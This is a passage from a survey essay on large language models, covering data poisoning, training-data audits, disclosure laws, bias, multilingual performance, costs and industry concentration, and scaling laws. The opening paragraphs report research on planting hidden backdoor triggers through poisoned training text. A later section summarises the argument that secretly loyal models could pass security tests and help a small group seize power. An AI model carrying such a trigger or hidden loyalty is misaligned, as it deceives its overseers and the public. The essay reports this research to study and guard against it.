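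Anthropic notes that nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing a model's safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve. Souly's group also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In related experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

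The fixed number also applies only to hidden triggers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models become at predicting ordinary text when part of their training data is corrupt. They found that the loss of quality is approximately C × ε^a, where ε is the corrupt share of the data, and C and a vary with the model and the length of its training. Adding clean text lowers ε, so it protects against this kind of harm, but it offers little protection against a small amount of text written to plant a hidden trigger.

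### Whether inspection can keep up

Computers can be used to inspect training data as well as to collect it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its OLMo models along with their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and links to the documents that contain them. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds.

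The speed comes from an index that the institute prepares in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase would come earlier or later, and discards the other half. It repeats this until it arrives at the right place. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 such steps, and a corpus twice as large takes only one more. (In practice the institute splits the index into parts and searches them at the same time.)

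This is a strong reply to the claim that inspection must fall behind collection, because the work hardly grows with the corpus when the searcher knows what to look for. But hashing finds only abuse images that someone has already catalogued, and a phrase search finds only phrases that someone thought to type in. Bender and colleagues made the same point about testing models for bias, where the tester has to decide beforehand which groups of people to ask about.

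Liu's group also warn that the documents their tool finds did not necessarily cause the model's answer. A model may have learned a fact from a paraphrase that the tool can't match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival method at finding the original, because each new name breaks the matching passage in two. Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but Liu's group say these need too much computation to work on trillions of tokens.

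Automated filters don't need a person to ask the right question each time, and developers rely on them for many purposes, including keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. Both audits show how filters can fail. C4's word list removed medical pages. LAION's filter for unsafe images looked only at the pictures, and 0.24% of the pairs it passed as safe had captions that were probably hateful. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that some deliberately planted text also survives a standard set of filters, although larger models kept less of its effect after instruction tuning. Developers therefore have to document what their filters remove, as Dodge's group recommend, or the filters will go unexamined too.

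Some teams have documented large corpora from the outset, as the Allen Institute did with Dolma. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes another such corpus, which holds 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text and is roughly ten times the size of C4. Its sources include research papers, American government documents, patents going back to 1782, out-of-copyright books, and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system. Its builders chose each source and checked its legal status before including it, which comes fairly close to the remedy that Bender's group proposed. Nobody has read the whole corpus, though, so it meets only the looser standard of documentation.

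These tools need access to the training data, which the public doesn't have for the most widely used models. OLMoTrace works for any model if the people running it have the model's complete training data, but for a closed model only the company does. An outsider can question a closed model and notice when it recites a known book. That is good evidence that the book was in the training data, but if the model doesn't recite the book, the outsider learns very little.

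The public record is also skewed toward open datasets, because Dodge, Birhane and Thiel all studied data that outsiders could obtain. LAION faced criticism, and withdrew its data, because it had published enough for others to check. Birhane's group points out that outsiders cannot audit OpenAI's own collection of images and captions, which LAION-400M was meant to imitate. That collection may be cleaner or worse than LAION's, so the published audits don't show that open datasets are worse than closed ones.

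### Disclosure by law

Companies have not become more forthcoming on their own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The European Union's AI Act now requires every company that provides a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". One aim, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, is to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

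Companies faced no penalty for breaching the duty until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the training summaries among those rules. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reads them as a sign that the Office expects companies to have their documents ready.

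California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted works or personal information.

The public can learn from these summaries where the text came from, which is more than most companies had volunteered, but nobody is required to have examined the text. A summary of C4 could have accurately stated that the text came from an April 2019 web crawl and had been filtered for offensive words. Readers would still not have learned about the patents, the test answers or the missing dialects, which Dodge's group found because it had the text. A summary can still help regulators and copyright holders decide where to ask further questions, and the AI Office can question a company directly.

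Courts can compel more detailed disclosure than either law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued the company for copying their books. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use under American copyright law, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The case revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Later that year the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The authors could claim the money because the lawsuit had produced a list of the files. People whose blog posts or private details are in a training set have no such list, and few could afford a lawsuit to obtain one.

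## Whose language and views a large corpus carries

A published list of sources shows where a model's training text came from, but not whose writing it is. Bender and colleagues argue that size doesn't guarantee diversity, even in a corpus of hundreds of billions of words, because some people's writing is more likely than others' to be left out before training begins.

### From the internet user to the training set

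Internet users are disproportionately young and from developed countries, and some of the sites developers rely on have an even narrower range of users. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.

People also have to stay on a platform to add text to it. Bender's group cite research on Twitter that found several cases in which the company suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them. People who leave may set up their own sites, but crawlers find pages by following links, so they are more likely to miss sites that few others link to. Bender's group give the example of a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination.

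Filters then remove more text. C4's filter dropped pages containing any of about 400 banned words, including "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so it also removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Bender's group inferred this from the list, and Dodge's audit later confirmed that the filter removed text in minority dialects at a higher rate. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to pick out web pages that resembled GPT-2's training set, so the tastes of Reddit's users shaped GPT-3 too.

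These losses multiply. Suppose a group's writing is 80% as likely as other people's to survive each of the four stages (access, staying, crawling and filtering). It is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, as likely to end up in the corpus. Collecting ten times as much text in the same way leaves that ratio unchanged, so the larger corpus is no more representative. But it also contains ten times as much of the group's writing, and a model needs a certain amount of text to learn a language or dialect. A bigger corpus can therefore make a model better at processing a minority's writing without changing whose views dominate.

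The Reddit figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe who used the site, not who wrote the linked pages. The imbalance between languages is much clearer. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. English has 41% and Fijian has 0.0001%. Polish, with 40 million speakers, has 2.04%, while Arabic, with 370 million, has 0.65%. Within English, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

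### Value-lock

Even a corpus that represented everyone fairly would go out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote or revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained before those edits would keep reproducing the older account. Bender's group call this **value-lock**, the risk that technology built on language models locks in older, less inclusive views. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

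The leading companies now release models far more often than that worry implied. The 53 models in Burkert's study came out between May 2024 and June 2026, and Anthropic released ten of them within about thirteen months. A new version isn't always trained from scratch, since a company can train an existing model further. Many assistants can also search the web, so they can report events from after their training. The original worry applies better to a downloaded open-weight model, which stays the same until someone retrains it.

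Web search and newer training text correct a model's old facts more easily than its old attitudes. A fresh crawl still contains decades of older pages, and training shapes how the model responds to what it finds online. Fine-tuning can change those responses, but it may only change the attitudes that are explicit in the model's output.

### Whether bias grows with size

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They adapted the matched-guise experiment from linguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave models tweets in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and in standard American English ("I am so happy..."), using prompts that never mentioned race. They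 then measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the adjectives that the older models linked most strongly to African American English. Americans had also chosen these words to describe African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. Yet when the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, most of the models gave more favourable descriptions than any that psychologists had recorded from people.

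Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers, known as human feedback, reduced open prejudice but had little clear effect on covert prejudice. Hofmann's group compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received this training, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Open associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance.

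This is also some of the best evidence on value-lock, although it is indirect. The models' stated views were closest to those of Americans in 2012, but their reactions to dialect were closest to American attitudes of the 1930s. Models built from recent web text had kept old attitudes, and fine-tuning had hidden them.

Two studies from 2026 found the same prejudice in newer models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten open-weight models to judge possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. For each adjective they calculated

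q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English)

where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. A q of 0.18 means the model found the adjective about 20% more likely. Averaged over the negative adjectives, q was 0.154 for African American English and 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin. Nearly all the models showed the pattern, but the effects were small, and only modestly larger than those of a trivial difference such as liking red rather than blue. For Nigerian Pidgin the models also raised the probability of positive adjectives, so it is less clear that they disfavoured its speakers overall.

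Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate tweets on twelve traits. Dialect bias grew when a model saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking job applicants. It also grew when the prompt named the dialect, a result the group presents as contradicting Hofmann's. But the tests differed, since Hofmann's group named a race and Kondapally's named a way of writing. Fine-tuning a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias on several traits, but less reliably when the model compared the tweets side by side.

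Neither study tested whether the prejudice grows with size. Research on other kinds of bias has done so, with mixed results:

- *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same split as Hofmann's group. At 405 billion parameters, explicit bias had almost vanished (a score of 0.03), while implicit bias had risen to 0.72.
- *EuroGEST* (2025) found that gender stereotyping in European languages rose with size in every family of models it tested.
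- *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that bias rose significantly with parameter count in nine of fifteen tests that set groups against each other, but in only one of fifteen that presented a group alone.
- *Melange* (2026) found that larger models were steadily fairer in one family of image-and-text models, but not in others.
- Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 recent models write some 650,000 stories in ten languages and found no detectable effect of size.

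Some of the disagreement comes from comparing models that differ in data and fine-tuning as well as size. The choice of test also matters. Le Jeune's group point out that the strongest models of early 2026 get nearly everything right on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias. Yet all 23 models the group tested produced harmful stereotypes when writing stories, and twelve tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance.

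Size alone doesn't reliably remove bias, and the subtler kinds sometimes grow with it. One likely reason is that human writing contains stereotypes, so a model that predicts the writing better also learns them better. *EuroGEST* found some evidence for this, since the models it tested generally stereotyped more in the languages they officially supported. If so, the process that makes larger models more capable also makes them better at learning prejudice.

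### Languages with little text online

Bender's group expected speakers of most languages to gain little from large models. Burkert's group, at the language-services company RWS, tested this by having each model translate English sentences into another language and back. Three other models then scored how much of the meaning had survived, from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Across 29 languages, the score correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl.

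The gap is narrowing. Between the oldest and newest models, the average for the ten languages with the least support rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for the best-supported languages other than English rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. Maltese averages about 0.74 across all the models despite having very little web text. Burkert's group suggest that carefully translated documents from the European Union, where Maltese is an official language, make up for the shortage.

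AI models do worse on harder tasks in other languages than in English, even when those languages are widely spoken. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) took a test of AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars and translated it into ten major languages. Seven models scored between 8.8 and 18.4 percentage points lower than in English. The group examined Claude Opus 4.7's failures in detail and found that about a third of its gap came from faulty translation of the test.

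The group also tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5 and concluded that scale doesn't close the gap. The last column below, calculated from their results, complicates that conclusion.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | English score (%) | Average of ten other languages (%) | Gap (points) | Other languages as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.9 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 55% |
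| 122 billion | 10 billion | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 62% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 27.6 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 62% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 31.6 | 18.9 | 12.7 | 60% |

The gap in points between English and other languages is widest for the largest model, but that model keeps a slightly larger share of its English score in other languages than the smallest model does. A weak model can have a small gap because it fails in every language.

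Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They ask a model each question ten times in each language and fit the line

t = m × s

where s is the share of correct answers in the source language, usually English, and t is the share in the others. If m is 1, the model's ability transfers perfectly. Between Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the raw gap on one test grew from 2.7 to 6.4 points, while m rose from 0.58 to 0.77. Transfer didn't always improve with size, however. OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters both scored about 0.82 on a test of factual knowledge. Over the twenty models the group studied, progress was slow with size but clear over time.

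A larger model can help because languages compete for capacity in a small one, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) found that enlarging an English model before adapting it to a new language reduced this competition, especially for languages with more text. But more parameters can't replace missing text. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) reports that a larger version of an image-and-text model performed better in Arabic and Chinese but worse in Basque and Luxembourgish.

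### Better service, on whose terms

In 2021 Bender's group cited an estimate that more than 90% of the world's languages, with over a billion speakers between them, had little or no language technology. Broad multilingual models have since reached many of those languages much faster than separate projects could have. Meta has built speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a translation system for a similar number. General assistants translate some languages that their developers did not specifically target. Even an imperfect translation tool may be a large gain for someone who had none before. This wider coverage is the strongest evidence against the claim that scale serves only those who already have the most.

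Models handle some of the languages they cover much worse than others. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on well-supported languages and below 50 on those with little text. A score of 80 usually marks an acceptable translation. The paper also found that popular multilingual tests mostly measure mathematics and factual knowledge, so rising scores on them can exaggerate how much models have improved at the languages themselves. Models may also read a language better than they write it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili and Amharic as in English, but that translating into African languages was notably harder for the models it tested.

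Speakers of these languages often also pay more. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that Amharic text needs 2.5 to 9.7 times as many tokens as English, depending on how a model splits words. Companies usually charge by the token, and each token takes computing power, so the same request costs more and uses more energy in Amharic. Developers could reduce the difference by changing how models split words, without making the models larger.

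The critics' other objections would remain even if the quality were excellent. Bender said in a 2022 interview that using text with its writers' consent should be the default. She also argued that nobody can make a general model fair in every situation, whereas people building for a particular community can ask what could go wrong there. Consent is especially difficult for languages with little text online, because the obvious way to improve a model is to collect more of their speakers' writing. A community that refuses may keep control of its language but get a worse tool. Groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media try to avoid that choice by building their own tools.

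## The cost of training and the concentration of the industry

A small organisation can build speech and translation tools for its own language, but it can't afford to train a rival to the leading general assistants. Bender and colleagues objected to scale partly because it makes the field expensive to enter. Later critics extended this objection, arguing that the pursuit of size leaves a few companies in control of what AI becomes.

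### How size becomes power

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who later became president of the Signal Foundation, made an early version of this argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power held by a few large companies, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Universities that want to study modern AI depend on those companies, which can therefore influence what the public learns about it. Whittaker compares this to the Cold War, when the American military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

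*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) explains how the preference for size sustains itself. Researchers judge models by their scores on a few standard tests, and they prefer to raise those scores by using larger models. Peer reviewers then ask for experiments at large scale. Most university labs can't pay for these, so they seek computing power from companies and have less reason to do work that might show that size is unnecessary.

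Developers outside the largest companies face a similar dependence. Nvidia's H100 chips cost up to $40,000 each, so 10,000 of them, the number of processors Patterson's group assumed for GPT-3, would have cost up to $400 million. Most developers instead rent chips from a cloud company, and often sell their models through the same company's platform. Their own customers depend on them in turn, and can end up competing with them. Jasper, a start-up, was already selling a writing assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which offered very similar help. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that cloud companies are best placed to profit from AI because every developer needs more computing power as models grow.

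Varoquaux's group also argue that the need to pay for ever larger models affects which uses companies allow. Their main example is OpenAI, which in 2024 softened its ban on "military and warfare" uses and later partnered with the defence company Anduril. The timing fits the argument, but it doesn't show that computing costs caused the change, since a company with modest costs might also want military customers.

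### The price of a frontier model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated what it cost to train 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. A developer can use its chips again after training, so the group charged each run only for the value the chips lost in the meantime:

Hardware cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

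Chips lose value at a yearly rate of 0.32 as better ones appear, so using a set of them for three months costs about 8% of their value at the start. After adding electricity, the group found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million.

That figure understates the barrier to a newcomer, who can't buy chips for only two months. Cottier and colleagues estimate that acquiring the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run. Renting avoids the purchase, but estimates based on public rental prices were on average about twice as high as those for owned hardware. For four models they studied in detail, pay and shares for researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of the development cost, and energy only 2–6%. Electricity costs therefore give developers little reason to keep their models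 small.

Costs have since risen faster. *Trends in AI*, by Epoch AI, the research organisation where Cottier's group worked, estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly the same growth in cost. Extrapolated from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost of a training run at the start of 2027 would be about $1 billion if costs grew 2.4-fold a year, and more than $4 billion if they grew 3.5-fold.

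Training is only part of what companies are paying for. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists the expected capital spending of five companies for 2026:

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion |

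Total spending, including data centres, chips and other infrastructure, is as much as $828 billion. The first four companies are spending nearly three times as much as they did two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

Even among these companies, most can no longer pay for it all from their ordinary business. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew by 23%. In the third quarter of 2026, all five companies in the table except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in as cash. A company that wants to compete at this level therefore needs either a very profitable existing business or investors willing to risk tens of billions of dollars.

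### Universities and the largest models

Ahmed and Wahed named the gap in computing resources the "compute divide". Their paper *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After the rise of deep learning in 2012, large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their share of the work at leading AI conferences. The divide therefore exists within academia as well as between academia and industry.

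*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines who built the largest of 650 notable models. It classes a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for models of its time. Academic labs built about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers built 81% of large-scale models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies working alone built 16 and universities working alone built one.

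Besiroglu's group found that, across the 25 largest topics in machine learning, a 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in papers' abstracts went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. This is a correlation, and the group suggests reasons for it besides money. Large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ. Some of the decline may also reflect academics' own choices, since they often prefer new questions to small improvements on old ones.

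Losing the ability to build large models matters less if academics can still examine them. After Google released BERT, the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. But academics can study models this way only if a company chooses to release them. The most widely used models are often the ones academics are least able to examine, as with the closed training sets described earlier.

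### When the investor is also the supplier

In 2023, three large cloud companies provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Varoquaux and colleagues. Much of this kind of investment returns to the cloud companies. The same paper cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that start-ups may pay cloud providers 80–90% of the money they raise in early funding rounds.

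The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents on three of these partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, calls the arrangement "circular spending". It gives these publicly reported amounts:

| Investor and developer | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
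|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Amazon invested in Anthropic in two instalments of $4 billion. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment it made with the second instalment. If providing $4 billion of computing cost Amazon $2 billion, for example, Amazon would make a $2 billion profit on the cloud fees, so $4 billion of Anthropic shares would have a net cost of $2 billion. Amazon also gains a demanding customer for its own AI chips, which Anthropic helps to develop.

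The arrangement has a legitimate purpose. Anthropic needs the computing, and paying for it partly with shares lets a young company grow before it has much revenue. But the investor takes less risk than the headline sum suggests. One cloud company noted in internal documents that it could use the equipment itself or sell the capacity to others if its partner ran out of money. An investor without data centres lacks this protection. Cloud revenue from these deals is weaker evidence of demand for AI than revenue from outside customers, because the seller supplied some of the buyer's money.

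### What the regulators found

FTC staff found that the investors had gained commercial advantages as well as shares. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as those it sold directly, so it couldn't win customers by selling better models itself. Some cloud companies could see their partner's confidential finances, and one received weekly revenue figures. One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. In return, the developers got discounted computing and technical help.

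The staff identified several possible harms. Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to chips, developers might find it hard to change supplier because of contracts and technical barriers, and the investors might use what they learned to build competing products. The staff didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they didn't measure the effect on competition.

Two of the FTC's commissioners objected to the discussion of possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, wrote that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry. He also suggested that AI might be the greatest challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant. He still voted to publish the report, and warned that the FTC must stop those companies from weakening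 a competitor by controlling AI developers.

European and British authorities examined the partnerships as possible mergers. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so it could not review the deal under merger rules. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned that year about more than 90 interconnected partnerships and investments involving the same few large companies. But it decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same decision on Microsoft and OpenAI, because it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. These decisions don't settle whether the partnerships harm competition, because merger law applies only once one company has gained enough control or influence over another.

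### Whether scale is the cause

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had data centres, customers and huge profits before anyone trained a large language model, and they would probably have had an advantage in selling AI models of any size. Varoquaux's group compare AI with desktop software, which a few companies came to dominate in the decades after the 1990s. That market became concentrated without giant models, so smaller AI models would not guarantee a competitive industry.

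The cost of scale has not limited the frontier to established companies. When Epoch AI compared the AI developers with the most computing power in late 2025, three of the top five were relatively new companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The other two belonged to Google and Meta. xAI was founded only in 2023, and its owner, SpaceX, now owns the largest known AI data centre, in Memphis.

Anthropic's spending shows how fast a newcomer can grow. It spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

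These cases weaken the claim that only companies with established chip and cloud holdings can compete, but they support the claim that few companies can. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Anthropic raised much of its early money from Amazon and Google, and xAI had the backing of the world's richest person. Scale seems to limit how many companies can compete at the frontier more than it determines which ones can.

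Open-weight models spread the technology further. Chinese developers release models that are only months behind the best closed ones, and a university or small company can run and adapt them without paying for the original training. Yet this has not given the Chinese companies equal market power. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Users of an open-weight model still need chips, which they may rent from the same cloud companies, and they depend on someone else to release the next version.

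Governments can also pay for scale. Besiroglu's group found that Chinese research organisations, with generous state support, built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry. In Europe, BLOOM was trained on a French public supercomputer. Outside funding can keep high costs from excluding universities, and the United States and Britain have both begun national programmes to give researchers computing power. Besiroglu's group recommend using this computing power for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety, outside scrutiny of large models, and tools for languages with few resources.

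Critics disagree about whether size is necessary. Whittaker's 2021 essay attributes AI's advances mainly to concentrated data and compute, which is close to what supporters of the scaling hypothesis believe. Varoquaux's group disputes that scale drives performance, partly because scores on many tests level off as models grow. If the group is right, the pursuit of size is largely a habit, and researchers could weaken it by rewarding work on small models. If Whittaker's earlier account is right, companies will keep building larger models because they are more capable, regardless of what academic reviewers prefer. Reducing concentration would then require public computing, competition law or other limits on the companies.

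### From market power to political power

Some AI safety researchers worry about concentration for a different reason. They fear that a few people who control very capable AI could take over a government. Varoquaux's group raise a similar concern, warning that concentrated control of AI weakens checks and balances and so makes AI's other risks worse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of the argument that AI could help a few people seize power. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, many of whom may refuse. Leaders could remove that obstacle by replacing those people with AI systems that obey only the leaders. The head of an AI company could also build secretly loyal models that would pass security tests and later act on the company head's behalf inside an army or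 government. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to overpower everyone else.

Scale reduces the number of organisations that can build the most capable models. If only five companies can train them, a leader who wants to use AI to seize power has to control or corrupt only one, and few others could match its technology. The danger also depends on how capable AI becomes. Dominating the market for ordinary chatbots gives a company commercial power, but chatbots can't replace an army. No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument is a prediction about how future AI might change a familiar political problem.

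Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies adopt rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Critics of the industry could support most of this, but they might prefer companies to publish their models openly. That would prevent a monopoly, but it would also give dangerous abilities to people nobody can supervise.

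### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that safety rules would increase concentration. Ferguson cites his own earlier warning that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would further entrench the largest technology companies. The reasoning is that testing, legal advice and paperwork cost roughly the same for every company, so they take a larger share of a small company's budget. Large companies can also afford to lobby for rules that suit them.

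Supporters of regulation reply that lawmakers can limit the strictest rules to the largest training runs. A company that can afford such a run can also afford to test the result. If compliance cost $10 million, for example, that would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. The cost of computing keeps far more companies out of frontier development than compliance would.

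The reply is weaker for rules that apply to everyone, or for a licensing system that lets existing companies help decide who may enter. It also weakens over time if the law defines a large run by a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, which halves the cost of reaching a fixed threshold. A rule that covers only the richest companies today could cover much smaller ones within a decade unless lawmakers raise the threshold.

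## Why larger models become more capable

Companies risk billions of dollars on a training run partly because they can estimate beforehand how well the finished model will predict text. They do this with **scaling laws**, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many smaller runs. These formulas predict a model's average error, but it takes a further argument to show that lower error leads to general ability, and people who accepted the formulas disagreed sharply about that argument.

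### Loss and how it falls

Developers measure the error as **loss**. For each token in a test text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its loss on that token is

loss = −ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of 0. If it gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69, and at one in a hundred it would be 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and its unit is the nat. A program that picked evenly among the seventy-five words that follow "In the" in the English Bible would have a loss of ln 75, or 4.3. A loss of 2 is equivalent to picking evenly among about seven tokens.

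In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law, which means that every doubling of size lowers it by the same percentage. For models with plenty of training text,

L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Where the amount of text is the limit, doubling the text multiplies the loss by 0.94. The network's shape mattered far less than its size. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters.

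Loss falls predictably as training compute grows, but slowly. Kaplan's group found that when developers divide their compute (C) in the best way, loss is proportional to C^−0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute, if the law held that far.

### The balance between size and data

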